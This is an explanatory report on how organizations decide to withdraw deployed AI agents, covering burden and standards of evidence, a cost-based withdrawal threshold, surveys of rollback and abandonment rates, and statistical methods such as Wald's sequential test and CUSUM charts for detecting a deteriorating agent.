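# The evidentiary burden of withdrawing a deployed AI agent from an organization

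## What does withdrawing an AI agent mean, and what has to be shown?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools or acting in other systems, with limited human direction. Organizations use agents to answer customers, write software, process invoices and search internal records. The term is loose enough that an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, wrote a report to distinguish "AI agent" from "agentic AI". IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* cites a figure from the professional services firm KPMG, which put adoption at 53% among US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more in the second quarter of 2026.

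Withdrawal is an organization's decision to stop using a deployed agent for some or all of its work. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, study the wider category of abandonment, meaning any decision to stop building or using an AI system, and they call it neither good nor bad in itself. Abandonment can spare people a system that does not work, but it can also discard a useful one. An organization can therefore err by keeping an agent that is worse than its alternative (wrongful retention) or by removing one that is better (wrongful withdrawal).

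Suppose a customer-support agent closes 1,000 cases a week and makes serious errors in 2% of them, or 20 a week, such as refunding the wrong account or cancelling a contract the customer wanted to keep. Whether that is a bad record depends on the baseline, the performance the agent is compared with. If the staff who used to do this work made serious errors in 1% of cases, the agent adds ten a week. If their rate was also 2%, the agent adds none and probably costs less. If the company never measured its staff's error rate, it can only guess at the baseline, even though it has a good figure for the agent.

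### Choices short of removal

A company with doubts about its agent can start with repair, which means changing the agent's instructions, tools or underlying model while it stays in use. The company then has to find what causes the errors and check that the change removes the cause. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that many owners tried repair before they gave the system up. The health-software company Epic, for instance, rebuilt its sepsis-prediction model on different inputs after independent investigations exposed flaws in the first version. Repair does not help people who object to the use itself, such as people who object to being watched by a surveillance system, however accurate it is.

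Narrowing the agent's permissions removes some of its tasks or reduces its autonomy. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that observe, agents that advise, agents that act once a person approves, and agents that act on their own. If the support agent moved down one level, it would prepare refunds and an employee would release them. To justify this step, the company has to show where the errors occur. Restricting refunds makes sense if 15 of the 20 weekly errors involve them, but achieves little if the errors are spread evenly over all kinds of cases. The company also needs some evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, because approval can become a formality under time pressure, as Gartner warns.

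Suspension is a temporary stop while somebody examines the evidence. A credible suspicion may be enough to justify it, as long as people can cover the work in the meantime. Suspension can also be partial. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but kept running them in Pittsburgh. This is one of several cases that Chappidi and Singh excluded from their count of abandoned systems.

Rollback is a return to an earlier version or to the earlier way of doing the work. It requires comparing the two versions and proving that the earlier one can still run. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a recovery procedure, tested in advance, that covers the old configuration, the versions of connected tools and any changes to the agent's stored memory. Some effects remain even after a successful rollback. The support agent's emails stay in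 customers' inboxes, and the company may never recover a misdirected refund.

Decommissioning permanently removes an agent, along with its access rights, data and place in the workflow. The company has to show that the agent is worse than its alternative and that repair will not change this, and it has to know what else depends on the agent. Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix told IT Brew that he recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days of activity, mapping the people and systems that use it, and deactivating it for a period before deleting it. The company has to separately cancel the keys and tokens that gave the agent access to other services. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that altered routines, distorted records and lost human skills can outlast the shutdown. The evidence for this is uneven, and Frimpong concedes that there is no independent account of how Amazon's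 discontinued hiring tool affected later hiring.

### Burden, standard and default

Suppose the support manager believes the staff did better. Somebody must check a sample of the agent's closed cases and find comparable cases that people handled. Whoever bears the evidentiary burden has the duty to do this work, and loses the argument if nobody does it. The standard of evidence is a separate requirement that sets how probable it must be that the agent is worse before the organization acts.

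Lawyers have long distinguished the two. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, separates the amount of evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default from the strength the evidence needs to win. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, draws a similar distinction: rules of proof determine both who wins when the judge is undecided and what "undecided" means. The problem also arises outside the courts. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, mentions firing employees and launching products as private decisions that raise it.

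The burden of proof can decide a dispute even when the standard of proof is low, because gathering evidence takes time and money. Johnson and colleagues report that lawyers in Idaho spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 attorney hours before securing a settlement for people whose care benefits an algorithm had cut. A manager inside a company can gather evidence more easily than an outside critic, but if reviewing 500 old cases would take a month the manager doesn't have, the company will never learn what those cases contain.

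If nobody produces any evidence, most organizations keep the agent by default, because removing it requires someone to act. In Kaplow's analysis of permits and licenses, the default hardly matters, because a tribunal always reaches a decision and uses the default only to break ties. A company has no such tribunal, so the default determines the outcome unless someone raises the question of withdrawal.

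Surveys suggest that few organizations have a procedure for deciding whether to withdraw an AI agent. Most of the 28 practitioners who answered Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no specific process for deciding whether to continue with an AI system. They also described five projects that their organizations continued but that they thought should have been stopped before or during development. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security vendor Token Security, 21% of organizations had a formal process for decommissioning agents. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors, polled more than 3,400 people in the field, and 12% said their organization had a documented and regularly tested way to shut down or override AI systems. None of these surveys counted agents that stayed in use because nobody decided whether to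 withdraw them, and Token Security benefits commercially from concern about agents. Even so, the lack of procedures is striking. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that each agent stop by default on an expiry date unless somebody renews it.

### How strong the evidence must be

The right standard depends on how much the organization loses from each kind of error. Let p be the probability that the agent is worse than its alternative, L the loss from keeping a bad agent, and W the loss from withdrawing a good one. Let S be the switching cost, which is what the organization must spend or lose to move to another vendor, tool or human staff. The organization incurs S whenever it withdraws the agent, rightly or wrongly.

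Keeping the agent costs p × L on average. Withdrawing it costs (1 − p) × W, plus S. Withdrawal is the cheaper course when

pL > (1 − p)W + S.

Adding pW to both sides gives p(W + L) > W + S, and so the rule is to withdraw when

p > (W + S) / (W + L).

Suppose the support agent works 50 weeks a year, each serious error costs $2,000, and the agent does the work for $100,000 a year less than staff would. If staff would make ten fewer serious errors a week, keeping the agent costs $1 million a year in extra errors but saves $100,000, so L is 900 (in thousands of dollars). If staff would make just as many errors, withdrawing the agent loses the $100,000 saving and prevents no errors, so W is 100.

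With S = 0, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. The company should then withdraw an agent that is probably fine if p is above 10%, because a 10% chance of losing $900,000 has the same expected loss as a 90% chance of losing $100,000. With S = 400, the threshold rises to 50%. With S = 900, it reaches 100%, which p cannot exceed, so the company should keep an agent that it knows to be bad. That last result depends on the one-year horizon. Over two years, L and W double while S stays the same, and the threshold falls to 55%. The rule leaves out money already spent on the agent because neither choice can recover it.

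Page derived the same rule, without a switching cost, for an antinausea drug suspected of causing birth defects. In his example, the drug brings benefits worth $300 million and, if it does cause birth defects, harm worth $1 billion. Wrongly withdrawing it loses $300 million, while wrongly leaving it on the market costs $700 million net. The threshold is therefore a 0.3 probability of harm, so a court that puts the probability at 0.45 should act, even though the drug is more likely safe than not. Kaplow likewise holds that decisions about future conduct, such as approving a drug or a merger, should depend on the sizes of the harms and benefits, and that a 50% probability has no special status. He adds that multiplying the stakes on both sides by the same factor does not change the balance. An agent's importance to the business therefore does not by itself justify a stricter standard.

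Suppose the company insists on 95% certainty, with S = 0. That standard is correct only if W / (W + L) = 0.95, so a wrongful withdrawal would have to cost 19 times as much as a wrongful retention. With L at $900,000, W would be $17.1 million, for an agent that saves $100,000 a year. At p = 90%, this company would keep the agent at an average cost of $810,000, when withdrawing it would cost $10,000 on average. A switching cost of $850,000 would also justify the 95% standard, but the company should then be able to account for that amount.

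The number 95 is familiar from statistical testing, where researchers commonly use a 5% significance level. That level is a different measure: how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance if the agent were no worse. *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* concludes that fixed significance levels generally don't match either the existing legal standards of proof or the best ones. It recommends likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

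Likelihood ratios also show how much evidence is needed to reach a threshold. If the company initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is worse, it needs evidence about twice as probable under a bad agent as under a good one to reach 10%. Starting from 1%, it needs evidence 11 times as probable. Two managers with different initial estimates can therefore accept the same threshold and the same audit and still disagree about withdrawal.

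Medicine provides some evidence of how people set such thresholds without calculating them. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived an equivalent formula for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the formula's use in tuberculosis and found that clinicians' intuitive thresholds ranged from 20% to 50%, while calculated ones were 2% to 3%. In one of the reviewed studies, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave a threshold of 52.5%, but their own estimates of the harms implied 2.8%, or 11.9% when the calculation included cost and regret. Clinicians seem to mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by waiting. Managers may likewise mind removing a sound system more than leaving a faulty one in place, though studies of tuberculosis clinicians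 are weak evidence about managers.

### Where the rule needs care

The losses are also guesses. If L could be anywhere between $400,000 and $1.9 million, the threshold with S = 0 is between 20% and 5%, a range the company can tolerate. With S = 400, the same range of L puts the threshold between 100% and 25%. An expensive switch makes the decision far more sensitive to errors in the estimate of L.

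p and L may also move together. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that the medical formula assumes they do not, and that it double-counts where the outcomes doctors want to prevent also define the disease. The same problem arises with agents, which are "worse" because of the losses they cause. An audit that finds a leaked customer file raises both the chance that the agent is bad and the damage a bad agent would do. The company can avoid the problem by dropping p and estimating the extra loss from keeping the agent, averaged across all possibilities, with savings counted as negative losses. It should withdraw the agent if that average exceeds S. With fixed losses this is the same rule as before, since pL − (1 − p)W > S rearranges the first inequality.

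The losses also fall on different people. Suppose that customers bear $600,000 of the $900,000, in missed payments and wasted hours that they never claim back. The company's own L is then 300. With S = 200, the threshold is 75% if the company counts only its own losses and 30% if it counts everyone's. Page traces the appeal of the 50% standard in court to a similar mistake. A wrongful $1 million verdict costs either party the same, so the two errors look equal, but they have very different consequences for everyone who might take such a drug.

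Finally, the formula compares only keeping the agent with withdrawing it today, but waiting can bring more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for this, which de Rooij and colleagues set out. Below the lower one, even a bad test result would not justify acting, and above the upper one, even a good result would not justify holding back. Suppose an audit flags a bad agent 80% of the time and clears a good one 90% of the time. It is worth running when p is between about 1.4% and 33% if S = 0, and between about 11% and 82% if S = 400. If S = 900, no audit is worth running, because no result could change the decision. These ranges assume the audit is free and instant, but a bad agent costs this company $18,000 a week, so a four-week audit with the agent still at work costs $72,000 if the suspicion is right. Suspending the agent for those weeks costs $8,000 in lost savings if the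 suspicion is wrong, plus whatever the company pays for temporary cover.

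## How often are deployed agents withdrawn, and for what reasons?

A company that doubts its agent needs an initial estimate of how likely the agent is to be worse than its alternative. Other companies' experience is an obvious source, but published withdrawal rates range from about 4% to 74%, mostly because they measure different things.

The highest figure comes from *The AI Production Paradox* (May 2026), a survey of 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries. It was published by Sinch, which sells infrastructure for customer messaging and calls. Of the organizations that had deployed an AI agent to communicate with customers, 74% had shut one down or rolled one back. The rate was 81% among those that described their guardrails (controls on what an agent may say and do) as fully mature. Nearly a third of respondents gave exposure of customer data as the cause. Another 22% gave hallucination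 (confident false statements by the agent) or risk to the brand, and 16% gave a lack of auditability, which Sinch explains as being unable to diagnose what went wrong.

According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel company recruited the respondents, who answered in January 2026. All were senior people at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch paid for the survey but had no part in choosing the respondents.

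### What the 74% counts

The survey question, reproduced in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), was whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". It sets no minimum duration or number of agents, so a company that rolled back one of its thirty agents for an afternoon counts the same as a company that permanently removed its only one. It also excludes agents that companies withdrew because they cost too much or because customers avoided them. The 74% may therefore overstate how often companies give up on an agent and understate how often they withdraw one for any reason.

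The 74% probably covers only organizations with an agent in production, because only they are likely to have been asked about withdrawals. Sinch usually describes the rate that way, though *Pilot purgatory is over* (Sinch, 2026) drops the qualification and refers to "nearly three in four enterprises". Only 62% of the organizations surveyed had an agent in production, and the other 38% were planning one. If the 74% referred to everyone in the survey, at least 12% of respondents must have withdrawn an agent and had none running in January. That is conceivable worldwide but not very plausible in Mexico, where Sinch found 49% with an agent in production and 85% reporting a withdrawal. Seven in ten of the Mexican organizations without a live agent would have to have withdrawn one. If the rate covers only organizations with an agent in production, about 46% of all those surveyed had withdrawn an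 agent (74% of 62%).

On the narrower reading, the organizations in the 74% still had an agent running when they answered. They had brought the old one back, replaced it, or withdrawn one of several. Companies that gave up entirely could not appear in the figures, because Sinch screened out organizations that neither used AI in customer communications nor planned to. The survey therefore provides evidence about rollback and suspension, but almost none about companies that decommissioned their agents and went back to human staff. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reported that 98% of respondents were increasing their spending on AI, which is consistent with this reading.

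The shares for each cause also need correcting, because they are calculated from everyone who answered the question, including the 24% who reported no withdrawal. Among organizations that did withdraw an agent, about 42% gave data exposure as the cause, 30% hallucination or brand risk, and 22% lack of auditability. Each respondent could apparently pick only one cause, so a data leak that nobody could trace was counted under either data exposure or lack of auditability, not both. Sinch has also published a second breakdown with decimals (30.7%, 20.8%, 16.8% and so on), but the decimals probably add no precision, because all six figures match whole percentages that total 101 and have been rescaled to total 100.

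These figures do not measure how likely a particular agent is to need withdrawing. If every agent had the same independent chance of being withdrawn at some point, and the typical company had run four agents, a 29% chance per agent would be enough for 74% of companies to have withdrawn at least one. If the typical company had run ten, 13% would be enough. Sinch did not publish the number of agents per company. Agents at one company also share staff, data and vendors, so their failures are not independent.

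### Do mature firms fail more, or notice more?

Companies with the best controls withdraw agents more often. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, said in a statement quoted by Customer Experience Dive that the most advanced organizations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner". Greg Carlucci, a Gartner analyst, told the same outlet that he considers a high rollback rate almost a positive, because it means that companies want to get their agents right.

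The survey cannot establish whether Morris is correct, because a company reports a rollback only if an agent failed and the company noticed. The observed rate is therefore roughly the failure rate multiplied by the detection rate. The table gives three invented pairs of failure and detection rates for mature firms, all of which produce the observed 81%. For simplicity, the table uses 74% as the rate at less mature firms, although that average includes the mature ones.

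| | Firms where an agent failed | Share of those firms that noticed | Firms reporting a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less mature firms | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Mature firms, if they only notice more | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Mature firms, if they only fail more | 99% | 82% | 81% |
| Mature firms, if they fail less and notice far more | 82% | 99% | 81% |

Sinch's explanation matches the second or fourth row. A critic who thinks elaborate guardrails make agents more fragile could choose the third, which the survey supports equally well. Morris's word "sooner" is also a problem, because the survey recorded whether a rollback had ever happened, not how quickly. Earlier detection changes the answer only for failures the company would otherwise never have noticed.

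At least two other explanations are possible. Mature firms may have more agents. In the four-agent example above, adding a fifth agent raises the chance of at least one withdrawal to 81%, which would account for the whole difference between the two groups. Sinch's data give this some support, because in financial services the organizations with the most mature guardrails were also the furthest along in deployment. Mature firms may also be quicker to act on a given fault because they are more likely to have a working rollback procedure, in which case some of their extra rollbacks would be wrongful withdrawals.

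Among technical leaders, 77% reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders, which suggests that awareness affects the reported rate. If the two groups come from similar companies, some business leaders don't know about rollbacks that their engineers carried out. The eight-point gap between technical and business leaders is slightly larger than the seven-point gap between mature firms and the average, so a different mix of job titles among the mature firms' respondents could affect the second comparison.

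Sinch treats a low rate as a sign of good performance when it compares regions, but as a sign of poor monitoring when it compares companies. In its edition of *The AI Production Paradox* for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Sinch attributes the region's below-average rate of 70% to privacy practices that appear to prevent incidents. It describes North America, which has the lowest rate at 63%, as deploying "with the most success", and the Asia-Pacific region, at 83%, as deploying "with the least success". Either interpretation could be correct, but choosing between them would require separate evidence on detection.

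Researchers could get that evidence by planting the same known errors in both groups' agents and counting how many each company catches. If mature firms caught 95% of them and other firms 80%, the implied failure rates would be about 85% and 93%, and Morris would be right.

The evidence is weaker still for the survey's practical recommendation, which is better communications infrastructure, the product Sinch sells. Sinch relies mainly on a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in AI deployment, the strongest among the 4,656 pairs of variables it examined. But Sinch itself reports that confidence does not go along with fewer failures, and 75% of confident respondents had experienced a rollback. Because the correlation is between two opinions, it doesn't show that companies with better infrastructure withdraw fewer agents.

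### Systems abandoned in public

The 4% figure comes from Chappidi and Singh, who used a public repository where contributors record incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries. They searched the field describing the owner's response for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", then read the 143 entries that matched. They dropped 52 because no AI system was involved or the owner had not really abandoned the system. The remaining 91 abandoned systems made up about 4% of the repository. Owners had already deployed 77 of the 91 (85%) before abandoning them.

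This 4% is a share of publicized incidents, so it isn't a withdrawal rate either. Nobody knows how many systems ran without attracting a complaint, or how many of those their owners quietly switched off. Chappidi and Singh also excluded systems that returned to use. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest, so it is not among the 91. A respondent to Sinch's survey might well have called the same change a rollback. Much of the difference between 4% and 74% comes from such choices about what to count.

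Ethical concerns, a category that includes discrimination and threats to privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 cases, and resource constraints to only 4. (For the other four categories of reason, the paper's text and its summary table give different counts.) This imbalance is roughly what one would expect from a repository of harms, and it also reflects which reasons become public. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, objected that it produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. In such cases, outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the withdrawal.

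Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners about systems in their own organizations, and the order of reasons was very different. The respondents described 12 systems that had been abandoned and five that continued despite the respondents' doubts. Technical and other development problems figured in 14 of these 17 systems, a lack of money, time or expertise in 9, and organizational problems such as changed priorities in another 9. Ethical concerns figured in 3 and legal ones in 1. But only one of the 12 abandoned systems, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, had been deployed, so the survey is mostly about cancelled projects. The sample is also small and was recruited through open calls on LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists, which attract people willing to talk about a failed project.

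Johnson and colleagues studied how withdrawals come about by examining 40 campaigns, 24 of which had ended with the owner abandoning the algorithm. This 60% share can't be taken as the success rate of such campaigns in general, because the researchers chose cases partly for the amount of public documentation and stopped adding them once new cases yielded no new themes. They also defined abandonment as a response to actual or potential harm, which excludes withdrawals made purely because of cost.

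They divide the process into six phases. In discovery, people learn that a system exists or that it may do harm. In diagnosis, they collect evidence, for instance by auditing its outputs or requesting official records. In dissemination, the criticism reaches a wider public, and in dialogue, the critics talk with the owner, who often begins by denying the problem. The fifth phase is the decision to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it. The last phase, death, covers what happens after abandonment, such as reviewing the system's past decisions or compensating people. A campaign can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

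Tessa, a wellness chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, went through most of these phases within days. The association released it in February 2022. In May 2023 NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they voted to unionize, and that it planned to direct callers to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as to count calories. An association vice president accused the activist of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

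Oregon's child-welfare agency decided to stop using a tool that predicted the risk of child maltreatment after piloting it for four years. It made the decision two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about racial disparities in similar tools, and after a US senator had contacted the agency with questions. Although the pilot had presumably produced more information about the tool, the story determined when the agency acted.

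Jordan's Takaful program, which uses an algorithm to allocate cash assistance, remained in use after a long investigation, whereas Tessa was withdrawn after a few screenshots. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents about Takaful in October 2021 and published its findings in June 2023. By then, following complaints, the government had stopped using the algorithm to set the amount of each payment but still used it to decide who was eligible. The program was still running when Johnson and colleagues finished their study.

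Johnson and colleagues found that owners were more likely to respond promptly to highly visible criticism, and these three cases suggest that visibility can matter more than the amount of evidence. But the press probably looks more decisive in these 40 cases than it is in general, because cases with a lot of press coverage are easier to document and so more likely to enter the sample. If a company withdraws a system because its own staff found problems in an audit, there may be no record for a researcher to find.

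*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found more varied reasons among governments. The Data Justice Lab report identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Officials' or politicians' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of these decisions, protest or criticism from civil society to 26, critical media investigations to 24, legal action to 19, and government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination to 13. Many cases had several causes.

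Only 31 of the 61 cases were withdrawals in this report's sense, where a public body had put a system into use before stopping it. Another 9 ended after a pilot and 3 during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the police may never have used. Among the 31 systems in use, critical media coverage played a part in 17 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. The researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, so this sample also favors publicized cancellations. Most governments kept no register of automated systems, so the researchers could not calculate what share had been cancelled.

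Which reasons appear most common therefore depends heavily on the source. Ethical concerns dominate a repository of harms, and Sinch asked only about governance failures. Practitioners and government officials, who see problems that never reach the press, give much more prominence to doubts about whether the system works. Poor performance and cost probably account for a larger share of withdrawals than public cases suggest, though 28 practitioners and 61 government decisions are limited evidence for this.

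These cases may not fully apply to agents. Most of the public systems were risk scores, fraud detectors or facial recognition, which produce assessments for someone else to act on. Tessa talked to people but did not carry out tasks in other systems. Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases in 2020, and Johnson and colleagues at the end of 2023, before most companies had current kinds of agents. Even Sinch's "agents" include web chatbots, and its questionnaire did not establish how much they could do without human approval. The older cases are more useful for understanding how organizations decide than for estimating how often they withdraw an agent.

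### What official statistics leave out

A national statistical office could avoid many of these selection problems because it samples businesses whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the main official surveys in the United States and Britain measure adoption, and their published figures do not count withdrawals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. It also publishes figures on what businesses use AI for and what holds back adoption.

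*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) describes the two questions behind the American series, which are whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks and whether it expects to use it in the next six months. The results show only the net change, which is the number of businesses that started minus the number that stopped. Use among companies with more than 250 employees fell from 13.5% in June 2025 to 12% in August, according to Notebookcheck's *AI adoption dips for first time as tech stocks keep climbing*. The same decline would appear if 1.5% of large companies had stopped and none had started, or if 6% had stopped and 4.5% had started. Some of it may be sampling error, since different businesses answer every two weeks.

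The Census Bureau surveys the same businesses every 12 weeks for a year, so it could use its existing data to count those that reported using AI and later reported not using it. This would still miss many withdrawals of individual agents, because a business that removes one agent and keeps another remains an AI user. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on the same survey, found that 43% of the firms using AI did so in more than three business functions. Such a firm could withdraw its agents from three functions without changing its answer.

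## How long does it take to detect that an agent is performing badly?

Detection lag is the time between when an agent starts performing badly and when the organization notices. Suppose the support agent from the earlier examples, which closes 1,000 cases a week, has been making serious errors in 2% of them, the same rate as the staff it replaced. Then the vendor changes something and the rate rises to 3%. The agent now makes ten extra serious errors a week and, on the earlier cost figures, costs the company $18,000 a week more than it saves. If the company reviews 50 cases a week, it will typically need four to seven months to establish by counting errors that the rate has risen.

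Five things have to happen before the company recognizes the problem. First, the agent makes an error, such as sending a refund to the wrong account. Second, the error has a consequence, such as the customer who was owed the money finding it missing from a bank statement three weeks later. Third, the customer complains or a reviewer happens to pick that case. Fourth, enough errors accumulate to distinguish a worse agent from an unlucky month. Fifth, someone with the authority to act accepts the finding.

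How quickly a team can detect an agent's mistakes depends on the agent's work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of the developers of 86 deployed systems. Teams with coding agents can compile and test the code, so they often learn of a fault within minutes. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals learns of mistakes only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

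Reviewing closed cases can shorten this wait, but only for errors that are visible in the record. A reviewer can catch a wrong account number the same day by checking it against the customer's file. If the agent cancelled a contract because it misunderstood the customer, the conversation may look fine until the customer objects. If such errors take six weeks to surface, every estimate below becomes six weeks longer.

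### Telling a worse agent from a bad month

A week's sample of fifty reviewed cases contains an average of one serious error if the agent's rate is 2%, and 1.5 if it is 3%. One week is therefore weak evidence of which rate the agent has. At a 3% rate, the sample contains at most one serious error in 56% of weeks, and at a 2% rate, it contains two or more in 26% of weeks.

The usual solution is to fix the number of reviews in advance and run one test at the end. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2%, and wants an 80% chance of catching the change if the rate is 3%. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. With n reviewed cases, the measured rate of a 2% agent varies around 2% with a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 / n), or 0.14/√n. To limit false alarms to 5%, the company has to set its alarm line 1.645 standard deviations above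 2%. For a 3% agent the standard deviation is 0.171/√n, and the line has to be 0.84 standard deviations below 3% to catch the agent 80% of the time. The two distances together must equal the gap of one percentage point:

1.645 × 0.14/√n + 0.84 × 0.171/√n = 0.01

This gives √n ≈ 37.4 and n ≈ 1,400, which is 28 weeks of reviewing. The alarm line is then at about 37 errors. An agent with a 2% error rate would average 28 errors over that period, and one with a 3% error rate would average 42.

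Detection time depends heavily on the size of the change. If the rate had doubled to 4%, the company would need about 400 cases, which would take eight weeks to collect. If it had risen only to 2.5%, the company would need about 5,200 cases, which would take two years.

A finding of "no significant deterioration" is also weak evidence that an agent is performing well. If the company tests after ten weeks, when it has reviewed 500 cases, it has a less than even chance of detecting an agent with a 3% error rate. Even after 28 weeks, the test would miss one such agent in five. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% takes about 2,600 cases, or a full year.

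All this assumes that the company knows the 2% baseline exactly. If it has to measure the baseline too, chance variation affects both figures, and it needs about 3,000 cases in each group. At 50 reviews a week in each group, that takes about 60 weeks.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The company can't simply repeat the same test every week and stop at the first significant result, even though waiting for the 1,400th case seems wasteful if errors accumulate early. Weekly testing would give a sound agent 28 chances to fail, raising the probability of a false alarm from 5% to roughly 20%.

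In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every case. It uses a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the serious error rate is 3%, divided by their probability if the rate is 2%. The ratio starts at 1. Each serious error multiplies it by 1.5 (3% divided by 2%), and each correct case multiplies it by about 0.99 (97% divided by 98%), so it takes about 40 correct cases to cancel out one error.

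If the reviewers find two errors among 50 cases in the first week, the ratio rises to 1.38. One error in the second week lowers it to 1.25, and three in the third raise it to 2.6. The results so far are then 2.6 times as probable if the agent has become worse as they would be if it had not.

The company stops and concludes that the agent is worse when the ratio reaches 16, or that it is fine when the ratio falls to 0.21. These limits follow from the error rates the company chose. It wants 80% of bad agents and only 5% of good ones to reach the upper limit, and 80/5 is 16. The other 20% of bad agents and the other 95% of good ones should reach the lower limit, and 20/95 is 0.21.

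At a true rate of 3%, the test takes about 860 cases on average, or 17 weeks instead of 28. The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the multiplications into additions. Each reviewed case adds 0.0022 on average. The test has an 80% chance of ending at the upper limit, whose logarithm is 2.77, and a 20% chance of ending at the lower limit, whose logarithm is −1.56. The average endpoint is therefore 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56, or 1.91, and dividing this by the unrounded gain per case gives about 860. If the rate is still 2%, the test takes about 690 cases on average. The average is highest, about 1,040, when the true rate is around 2.5%, and an individual run can exceed 1,400.

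The limits of 16 and 0.21 come from conventional error rates, and the earlier cost rule gives different limits. A company that starts from a 5% suspicion and can switch for free needs a ratio of only 2.1, which a 3% agent reaches in seven or eight weeks on average. If switching costs $400,000, the company needs a ratio of 19, which takes about 27 weeks. An expensive switch therefore makes the company more reluctant to act and also means it should collect evidence for longer.

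The limit is low enough that roughly 40% of sound agents would eventually reach a ratio of 2.1 by bad luck. The company should accept this only because wrongly withdrawing a sound agent loses little when there is no switching cost.

### When nobody knows the date of the change

Wald's test suits a company that already suspects its agent is performing badly. If the agent performs well for months before it deteriorates, the good results push the likelihood ratio down, and the test ends by concluding that the agent is sound before the decline begins.

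Companies often won't know when an agent changed. Its performance depends on both the model and the software around it. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies' real work. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64 out of 100 in one product and 53 in another. A vendor could cause a change of that size by revising its software while the model's name stayed the same.

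The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") chart, a tool from factory quality control, handles a change at an unknown date. It uses the same multiplications as Wald's test, but the company resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that a long run of good months doesn't offset later errors. The chart has no lower stopping limit, so monitoring continues until the ratio reaches the alarm level.

Because monitoring never ends, even a sound agent will eventually set off an alarm. The company has to choose between fewer false alarms and faster detection. The table gives approximate averages for three alarm levels, assuming 50 reviews a week.

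| Alarm when the ratio reaches | Time between false alarms if the rate stays at 2% | Delay if the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 cases (30 weeks) | 410 cases (8 weeks) |
| 16 | 7,400 cases (3 years) | 890 cases (18 weeks) |
| 50 | 27,000 cases (over 10 years) | 1,380 cases (28 weeks) |

The best alarm level depends on what the company does after an alarm. If it suspends the agent for a four-week audit, a false alarm costs $8,000 in lost savings on the earlier figures, plus temporary cover. Lowering the alarm level from 16 to 5 adds about $10,600 a year in false-alarm costs, excluding temporary cover, but the company detects a real deterioration ten weeks sooner, which saves $180,000. The lower level is therefore worthwhile if the agent has more than about a 6% chance of deteriorating in a given year. It would be much too low if every alarm led to decommissioning.

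False alarms also increase with the number of agents. A company with 20 agents like this one, each with its own chart and an alarm level of 16, would get a false alarm every seven or eight weeks. The person who receives them may start to ignore them, which would lengthen the last part of the lag, acceptance by someone with authority.

### Rare errors, mixed cases and tired reviewers

The most damaging errors are often so rare that an increase in them is hard to detect. If the agent sends one customer's file to another in 1 of every 10,000 cases and this rate doubles, a test with the same 5% and 80% settings would need roughly 80,000 cases to detect the change. That would take 80 weeks, even if staff read every case the agent closed. Finding no leak in 1,400 reviewed cases offers little reassurance, since the rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or two leaks a week.

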